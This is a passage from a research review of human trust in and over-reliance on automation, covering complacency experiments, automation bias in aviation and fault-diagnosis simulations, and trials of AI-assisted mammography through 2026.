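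The officers of the Royal Majesty relied on the GPS without checking it, which was misuse. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Abuse includes leaving operators with the leftover tasks that Bainbridge had complained about, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that it can cause misuse and disuse. They also blame designers for much disuse, because they often ignore how rare a dangerous condition is when they set the sensitivity of its alarm.

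The terms are useful because they separate too much reliance from too little, which call for different remedies. But an investigator who applies one has judged someone's reliance without explaining it. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be misusing it, or may be dividing attention sensibly between it and other tasks. To decide which, the investigator has to know how often checking was warranted. Trust is only one possible cause of reliance, and Parasuraman and Riley say that large individual differences and interactions between the causes make people's use of automation difficult to predict.

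### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See brought together research on trust in people and in machines. They treated trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about the machine and leads to an intention to rely on it. The operator may still not act on that intention if, for instance, there is no time to switch the automation on. They grouped what people can know about a machine under three headings that Lee and Moray proposed in 1992.

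*Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. An operator of the milk plant might trust the pump because it has kept the right flow all week, because its method of matching the incoming flow makes sense, or because its designers built it for this job.

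Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only the record cannot judge whether a new situation will differ from past ones. The receiver on the Royal Majesty had performed well for three years, but the officers needed to understand its process to predict what it would do without its antenna. The process is harder to understand in complex automation, where Lee and See thought trust mattered most because people cannot work everything out for themselves.

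### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See distinguished calibration from resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when a machine's capability changes. If the machine ranges from poor to excellent while trust hardly moves, resolution is low. They also described specificity, which is whether a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system over its lifetime. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that researchers mostly cite Lee and See for these distinctions and seldom for their model of how trust develops.

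Suppose an automatic system is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, and 80% of days are clear. On average it is right

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

of the time. A supervisor whose trust is always 88% matches the average perfectly, yet is wrong every day. Trust is 7 points too low in clear weather and 28 points too high in fog. A researcher who compared average trust with average reliability would find perfect calibration, although this supervisor has no resolution at all.

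Constant trust can also lead the supervisor to worse decisions. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time by hand in any weather. The automation is right 88% of the time overall, so a supervisor with constant trust would use it every day. A supervisor who takes over only in fog would be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of the time, which cuts errors by a third. How much resolution helps depends on whether the person can do better than the automation where it is weak. If fog also reduced manual accuracy to 50%, the automation would be the better choice every day, and resolution would not change the decision.

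### Whether trust predicts behaviour

In the pasteurisation plant experiments, Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust in the automation and use of it, and John Lee found that operators more often checked controllers they did not trust. The conditions made such links easier to find. Participants had only one plant to run and could change modes freely. They also rated their trust repeatedly, which may have prompted them to act consistently with their ratings. The correlation partly reflects the effect of use on trust, since using a reliable pump gives people reasons to trust it.

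One questionnaire measures "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to trust automation. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people with high scores detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. This is the reverse of what one would expect from their scores. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, as some research on trust between people has found. At the least, a general tendency to trust is a poor guide to how someone will monitor a particular system.

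The review of mathematical models cites evidence that trust and reliance are more closely linked when automation is complex and the situation is new. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides people's decisions to rely on automation they don't fully understand. On a simple, familiar task, people can base that decision on the readings.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined results from earlier experiments on what shapes trust. Across 16 studies, it found an average correlation of 0.34 between trust and the factors that researchers had examined. Trust correlated more strongly with features of the automation (0.41) than with features of the person (0.16), which supports Muir and Moray's emphasis on competence. Because the analysis did not cover how trust affects behaviour, it does not justify using a trust rating to predict whether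 someone will check the machine.

### Measuring calibration in AI studies

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested trust calibration with an AI system that judges whether a skin mark is likely to be melanoma. Each of 418 people in the UK saw 15 cases, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A further group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same skin mark.

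Only this warning about limitations reliably changed calibration compared with seeing no examples, and only on some measures. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but this is weak evidence against learning from experience because the researchers did not tell participants which predictions were correct. The milk plant's operators, by contrast, could see how much milk they had wasted.

The set of 15 cases participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while what they had learned beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of the effect comes from how they scored calibration, which was the distance between trust and the AI's actual performance. Because performance differed between sets, the scores would differ even if everyone gave the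 same trust rating throughout. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. Someone who says they trust a prediction may just be estimating its accuracy.

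In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to applying trust calibration to open-ended decisions. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was justified in trusting the answer but had asked the wrong question. Calibration assumes a known right answer and settled goals and options. Benk and Sokol also note that researchers often measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in the same way, by counting how often people follow the AI, so such studies cannot show that one leads to the other.

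They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and the milk plant was one. Many larger tasks also have parts that can be checked, such as whether a program runs or a quotation is accurate. A supervisor can calibrate trust in those parts without a comparable measure for the whole task.

### What calibrates trust and what only raises it

Many things that increase trust have nothing to do with how well a system works. Lee and See collected examples from websites, where cool colours, a balanced layout and photographs of the organisation made people more trusting. More realistic images made people rely more on an aid that pointed out targets, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. People normally respond more slowly to alarms after many false ones, but in one experiment they stopped doing so after hearing a rumour that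 false alarms were rarer than they really were. Such methods raise trust equally in good and bad systems, and they improve calibration only if trust was too low to begin with.

Information about when the automation fails is more promising than an overall accuracy figure because it gives people a way to tell good conditions from bad ones. When pilots knew that a display's predictions of other aircraft's paths were not fully reliable, they divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. Training air traffic controllers in how a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate. In a laboratory detection task, people gave more weight to the better sources when brightness indicated how reliable each source was. Researchers later tested the same idea on pilots, using displays that showed an aid's confidence in each case.

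Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". They recommended showing operators how past performance varied with the situation, along with intermediate results they can understand. They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes do better overall, if people could tell when to rely on it. In the weather example, a system that switched itself off in fog would be useful on fewer days. But the supervisor would get the full 92% without having to judge when to take over, provided they had kept up their manual skills.

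## Missed failures of reliable automation, 1993 to 2010

Operators of the simulated milk plant usually noticed when a pump failed, but they had only the plant to look after, and most supervisors have other work. Bainbridge had claimed in 1983 that people stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked well for a long time, and NASA's database of aviation incidents already had a category for this called "complacency". Researchers began to test the claim directly at the end of the 1980s. Their results depended largely on what else people had to do.

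### A first test with little sign of complacency

The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give air traffic controllers a computer aid that would warn them of possible collisions. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) examined whether people with such an aid would stop looking for possible collisions themselves. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to find any two that were at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had an aid that pointed out these pairs but missed two of them, one early in the session and one near the end.

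The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the unaided students caught 36. Thackray and Touchstone had expected a clear difference. They suggested that the aided students stayed attentive because they had been told in the instructions that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. Both groups reported similar effort.

The aid's one drawback was that students using it took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first conflict it missed, twice as long as unaided students (14.1 seconds). Each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a slow search still counted as a success. If the conflicts had disappeared after 20 seconds, the aided group would probably have missed many more.

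### Three tasks at once

Participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had less time and more to do. They worked on a simple flight simulation with three windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four engine gauges.

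When a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position, the automatic system usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, according to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on 24 of the participants. For one group, the system's reliability stayed the same, at either 14 faults corrected out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56%). For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

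People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose automation had variable reliability detected 82%. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, reports that people who watched the gauges without automation while doing the other two tasks detected over 75% of faults. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected a smaller share of faults than the variable-reliability group.

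Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this from the work of psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device if it always behaves the same way. Frequent failures alone were apparently not enough to prevent a fixed view, since people whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose automation missed two. But only a handful of people worked under each schedule, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

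In a second experiment, different participants supervised only the gauge system. They detected almost every fault it missed, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and an hour or two of dependable automation did not by itself make people stop looking. The problem arose when participants also had to do two other tasks that needed constant action. The extra tasks also explain much of the difference from Thackray and Touchstone's result, since their students had only the radar screen to watch.

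As a rough estimate, a 33% detection rate implies that participants looked about once every 30 seconds, if each fault lasted ten seconds and one glance was enough to recognise it. Looking every 12 seconds would have caught about 83% of the faults. But the pointers fluctuated all the time, so one glance may not always have been enough, and the participants may have looked more often than every 30 seconds.

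The experimenters had asked for some of this shift of attention. They told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also to supervise the automation and respond to anything it missed. The shift can also be useful. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, automating the gauges improved performance on the other two tasks by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

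The participants in these experiments were not professionals, who might monitor better. Parasuraman's group later gave the same three tasks to eight experienced pilots. According to Morrison, the pilots detected about 70% of faults by hand and about 55% of those that the automation missed. This is a fall of about 15 percentage points, compared with more than 40 for the non-pilots. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only eight pilots. It is also unclear how much their flying experience helped, because none of them had used this simulation at work.

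*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) used a task closer to the participants' actual job. It tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close to each other. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it failed to warn of one conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

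The researchers also recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who detected it. This is more direct evidence of complacency than a missed failure, because it shows that these controllers were checking less. It does not show whether they looked less because they trusted the aid or because they tended to scan the radar less than other controllers.

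### Looking without noticing

In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues tested whether people missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere. They laid the engine gauges over the tracking task, so that people tracking the target were also looking at the gauges. Participants still detected fewer faults with automation than by hand. People can evidently look at a display without attending to all of it, as the officers on the Royal Majesty did when they read the GPS position and missed the letters beside it. Putting information in a pilot's line of sight, as head-up displays do, therefore doesn't ensure that the pilot notices it.

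Thoughts can also drift away from the task. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a 2018 study of 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that people's minds did not wander more when the automation was more reliable, although people whose minds wandered were less engaged in the task. The lack of a difference fits the earlier evidence that supervisors miss failures mainly because other work takes up their attention, but 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability.

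### When the automation fails only once

In the 1993 experiment the automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes. Most real systems fail far less often, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation miss only one fault in a half-hour session. People who also had the tracking and fuel tasks were more likely to miss the fault than people who only supervised the gauges, and more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the start. Other researchers have since given drivers a similar test.

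Experiments like this are realistic but inefficient, since each person provides only one result. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people could detect a single failure, over three sessions of flying a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and they measured trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduced a new questionnaire in 2019, cites evidence that people who trust automation more monitor it less effectively. In the experiment that Lee and See cited, by contrast, people with a greater general tendency to trust automation monitored it more effectively. The results need not conflict, because someone who trusts machines in general can still distrust a particular one.

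The first-failure effect is the idea that people handle the first failure after a long reliable run worse than later ones, because the first makes them more careful. Some experiments support it and others don't. Thackray and Touchstone's results don't clearly support it. Students with the aid were significantly slower than students without it at the aid's first failure but not at its second. The gap closed mainly because the unaided students had slowed from 14.1 to 23.9 seconds by the end of the session. The aided students took almost as long to find the second missed conflict (26.0 seconds) as the first (28.2). They may have become both more careful and more tired, with the two changes cancelling out, but the experiment could not separate them.

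Small samples add to the uncertainty. If 14 out of 20 people detect the first failure and 18 detect the second, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Experimenters also differ in how long they let the automation work before it fails and whether they warn people that it can fail, which matters because someone who expects an occasional failure has less to learn from the first one.

### How reliable an aid needs to be

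A supervisor who misses most of the automation's failures may still do better with it than without it. If an aid detects a share *r* of all faults and the supervisor catches a share *p* of those it misses, together they detect

*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*

of all faults. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable aid detected 87.5%. Supervisors who caught a third of the rest brought the total to about 92%, well above the 75% or so that people detected by hand. The less reliable aid detected 56%, and the same supervision brought the total to only 71%, slightly worse than having no aid. On these figures an aid has to detect about 63% of faults before it starts to help.

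Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached a similar figure in 2007 by combining results from earlier experiments on aids that diagnose a situation or warn of a problem. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time leaves people worse off than having no aid. This figure is an average across different tasks, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. A less reliable aid can still help people who are bad at the task or can check the aid's output quickly, while a person who is already 95% accurate may need a much more reliable one.

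The formula also shows why averages can hide the harm from complacency. If supervisors had caught 75% of the faults the better aid missed, as they did when working by hand, supervisor and aid together would have overlooked 3% of faults instead of 8%. As an aid becomes more reliable, the supervisor's contribution to the total caught shrinks towards zero. But the formula counts all faults equally. A fault that the designers did not foresee is more likely to get past the automation, and it may also be among the most dangerous.

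### Experiments since 2010

Later studies have confirmed that workload matters and raised doubts about how well people adjust to how reliable automation is. In 2019 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues asked 96 people to supervise three automated displays at once. The automation was right 70% of the time on one display, 85% on another and 95% on the third. People detected fewer of its failures when their workload was high, and they overlooked its misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays, although the least reliable one failed six times as often as the most reliable.

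Their detection of failures also varied little with reliability. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people tend to form one level of trust for a whole system, which Lee and See would call low specificity. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when working by hand.

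*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that workload may have its effect because busy people stop keeping track of how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier impression of it. If so, supervisors would be slowest to notice that automation had got worse when they had the most other work. The experiment did not test this explanation, because all its participants had only one task, classifying ships with the help of an aid, and so had time to see how well the aid performed.

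### Whether a missed failure is complacent

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected around 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so even a supervisor who divides attention optimally, as in Senders's sampling model, will miss some failures. In their view, a supervisor is complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, and too sceptical if they check more often. To show complacency, a researcher would have to know the optimal rate and measure how often the supervisor checked.

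The 1993 experiment did neither. To catch every ten-second fault, participants would have had to look at the gauges at least 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable automation, they would have found two faults in that time, or one for every 30 looks. Whether checking that often is worth the effort depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with poor tracking, which a laboratory simulation cannot really establish. The participants also had instructions to focus on the other tasks.

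But some of the results are hard to explain as good use of limited attention. When the automation missed seven faults in a block, 60 looks would have found about one fault for every nine looks, so people should have checked more often than when it missed two. Yet the two groups detected a similar share of the missed faults. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people with variable-reliability automation caught far more faults than those with constant-reliability automation, without doing significantly worse on the manual tasks. The constant-reliability group could therefore probably have checked more without doing much worse on those tasks. In Foroughi's experiment, people divided their attention equally, which also suggests that their sampling was less than optimal.

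Another reply was to build a task in which researchers knew how much checking was needed. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Each diagnosis had a known set of readings that a careful person would look up to verify it. People looked up fewer readings than this, so the experiment met much of Moray and Inagaki's demand. The researchers still assumed that full verification was the right standard, which is reasonable for a life-support system but would be excessive for many everyday tools.

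Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a different objection in 2004, calling complacency a folk model, an everyday notion that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. An investigator finds that a crew failed to notice something, calls the crew complacent, and then cites complacency as the cause. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance", which assumes a state of mind that nobody had measured.

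Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had given the concept a measurable meaning and gathered a lot of evidence about it. The reply is convincing for the experiments, because they compare the same task with and without automation, and because the attention account made a testable prediction that the effect should disappear when people have nothing else to do. The reply is less convincing for accident reports, because investigators seldom know how often a crew checked a display or how often they should have. When investigators use the word, they blame the crew without adding information about the accident.

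*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, and put less emphasis on the operator's character than earlier work had. It concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. On this view, a manager who wants fewer missed failures should look first at the supervisor's other tasks.

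### Practice and training

According to the same review, practice alone does not solve the problem. In the 1993 experiment, the constant-reliability group did not get better at monitoring over two hours of work, even though the automation kept failing. This may be partly because people do not find out about the failures they miss. In that simulation, an undetected fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so a participant who missed most of the faults could believe there had been very few.

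Training people to divide their attention seems more useful. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the trainer changes which one matters most, so that they learn to shift their attention deliberately. Metzger and colleagues reported in 2000 that this training helped people detect failures of automation. It addresses the cause that the multitask experiments identified, but there is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over from a simulation to a job.

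In Bahner's experiment, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked it more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could be wrong. Explaining how an aid behaves may help too, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely without such an explanation. Making people accountable for their results has also reduced errors in experiments with decision aids.

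Variable reliability had the largest effect, raising detection from 33% to 82%. It is not a practical remedy, because designers would have to make good automation worse part of the time, which Bainbridge had already advised against.

### Temporary return to manual control

A better way to break up a long automated period is to return the task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same three tasks over three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes with automated gauges, one group handled the gauges manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did this. A control group kept the automation throughout.

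Morrison's collection gives figures from an early report on 18 non-pilots in three groups. All three groups detected only about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two groups that could return to manual control detected about 62% on average, while the control group showed no such improvement. The results were similar whether everyone took over or only those who were doing badly. Experienced pilots also benefited from a period of manual control.

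The improvement faded over the following blocks. In a further experiment, participants took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, and this kept detection higher for the rest of the session. The researchers inferred that designers could choose how often to return a task to the operator based on the level of detection they needed. This inference goes beyond the evidence, because nobody had compared several schedules or followed people for longer than a few sessions.

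The reason ten minutes of manual work should help is uncertain. The work may renew people's interest in the gauges or weaken a fixed belief that the automation can handle them. It also exposes people to many more faults, because they had to deal with every fault themselves instead of only the few that the automation missed, and frequent signals make people readier to report the next one. If this exposure is the main reason, inserting test faults might work as well as handing over the task. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift to preserve skill, and the same period could also help people catch faults that the automation misses.

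However, handing tasks back and forth too often harms performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control, with either the participant or the computer deciding when. Participants made between three and ten switches in 20 minutes. Performance got worse on each of the three measures that applied as the number of switches rose, but the decline was smaller when participants controlled the switching themselves.

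Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried to use brain activity to time the changes better. A computer calculated an index of engagement from each participant's EEG and used it to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic control. Each participant had a partner who received the same sequence of switches, regardless of the partner's own brain activity. Matching the switches to a person's EEG made no significant difference to performance, although it gave people prone to complacency better situation awareness.

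In their next experiment, participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds at a time. They managed the fuel worse and reported a higher workload than partners whose tracking switched at the same times but outside their control. The earlier study had found an advantage for personal control, but each press there gave two minutes of automation. Deciding every few seconds whether to hand over a task is itself work. Neither experiment returned the monitoring task to the participants, the step that had improved detection in Parasuraman's experiment.

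## Following wrong advice, from cockpit checklists to medical AI

In the multitask experiments, people missed faults that the automation did not report. An aid can also report something false or recommend the wrong action. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots respond to such aids, named the tendency to rely on them automation bias. Other researchers have since found it in process control and medicine.

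### Checklists, fire warnings and ice

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared how crews using different checklists handled an engine shutdown in a simulator. Some crews had a paper checklist, some had an electronic one on which they acknowledged each item themselves, and some had an electronic one that sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75% of the crews with the self-sensing checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

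These percentages probably come from very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what seems to be the same simulation, with 12 airline crews and three types of checklist. That would be about four crews for each type, with three making the error on the self-sensing checklist and one on paper. Even if the type of checklist had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Mosier and colleagues also concluded that crews gather less information when they carry out the steps from memory, so the problem was not limited to electronic checklists.

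In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report a later simulator study of 25 airline pilots. During one flight a message announced an engine fire, but none of the other instruments showed one. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire, according to Aviation Today. Every pilot who received the false warning shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier (2009) calls this "phantom memory" in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*.

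Shutting down the engine may have been reasonable, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. The false memories are stronger evidence of bias, because these pilots believed they had confirmed the warning when they had not. But the experimenters asked only afterwards, so the pilots may have misread their instruments at the time or misremembered them later.

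*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a laboratory test that compared people working with and without an aid. Eighty students kept a cursor on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

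Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it didn't report, while students without it missed only 0.18 (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Judging by their scores, unaided students handled almost all of the events covered by those instructions correctly.

Even so, the aid raised the overall score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it helped with the other 88 events. At the rates Skitka found, it would have stopped improving the score once it was wrong on about one event in five. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that students would have trusted a worse aid just as much.

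Wrong advice is more dangerous when the correct action is the opposite of the recommended one. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested 27 pilots in simulated icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display that recommended what to do. Either display helped when it was accurate. When it was wrong, the pilots using it did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel through the controls that the aircraft was not behaving as the display implied.

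Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information about the ice. But when John McGuirl and Sarter compared the two types of display again in 2006, with 30 instructor pilots, they did not find this difference. The original groups had only nine pilots each, so the first result could have been due to chance.

### How people check a fault diagnosis

These studies recorded what people did but not what they looked at before deciding. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch measured checking directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using the simulated spacecraft life-support system from Bahner's experiment. When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and the aid names a cause. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so the simulator can log every reading the operator consults.

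Verifying a diagnosis took two readings for simple faults and three or four for harder ones. In the hardest cases, operators had to consult two readings and adjust the system twice to see how it responded. An operator's checking score was the share of these necessary steps they took before ordering a repair. Someone who looked at three of four necessary readings would score 75%.

In the first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. They had practised for hours, and the researchers had explicitly warned the aided students to check each diagnosis. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The rate ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same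 fault.

Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, presumably because they had noticed something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the readings contradicted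 it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

This experiment also tested the effect of having seen the aid fail. For half the students, the aid had given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). The number of correct diagnoses in between (five or 20) made no significant difference.

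Students who had seen the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust. But they kept checking throughout the session, consulting 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. A manager who measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off. The result agrees with Bahner's finding about training, but it rests on 11 mistakes in a session of at most two hours, whereas workers may use a real aid for years between failures.

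The share of people who accept a first wrong diagnosis varies widely. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21% in one of Bahner's earlier experiments and 75% in another, though both used this simulation. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how many operators would follow an error in a real plant.

### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

One explanation for automation bias is that people try to save effort. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 98% of the necessary checks when a fault needed only two readings, and 91% when they also had to adjust the system. Time pressure has a similar effect. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots checked more information when their instruments disagreed, but searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses when hurried.

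Another explanation is that people regard the computer as an authority. Skitka found that students who believed the aid made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Yet on average the students underrated the aid, estimating that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that students rated automated aids above human ones in questionnaires but were more likely to disregard the automated aids in practice. Believing that the machine is superior may explain some people's errors, but many people follow a machine's advice even though they know it can be wrong.

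People may also feel that they share responsibility with the aid and so try less hard, as members of a group sometimes do. Students who agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But Skitka asked them after the task, and students who had simply followed the aid might well describe it that way in hindsight.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and automation bias linked the two through attention. It argued that experience with a reliable aid leads people to give less attention to the evidence behind its output. They may then skip a check, as people do when they neglect an automated gauge, or look at the right reading without taking it in, as the four students did. This account can accommodate the other explanations, since effort, perceived authority and shared responsibility could all lead people to withdraw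 attention.

It fits the results from the life-support simulation well, since inattention explains 10 of the 11 errors in the second experiment. It fits less well when someone knows about contradictory evidence but gives it too little weight. Reminding people to check the evidence will not help those who have already seen it and then deferred to the computer.

### Medical AI before 2025

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, links over-reliance on AI and other autonomous systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Medicine offers some of the best-controlled evidence on AI advice because researchers can often establish the right answer with a biopsy or follow-up.

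From the late 1990s, American clinics used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and was supposed to improve cancer detection. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that when the software failed to mark a cancer, people reading mammograms with it were less likely to find the cancer than people reading without it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

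Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right on 80% of the cases with a correct suggestion and 20% of those with a wrong one. The gap was smaller for the most experienced, who were right on 82% and 46%. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct suggestions.

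Other studies from this period found that doctors gave AI advice too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists often failed to benefit from accurate AI predictions because they underweighted them. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

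In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, possibly because people who know a task well can also tell better when to overrule the AI. The AI systems in these studies are now old, so the results are a better guide to how people use advice than to what current AI can do.

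### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. In results from 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The final results, in 2026, showed that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

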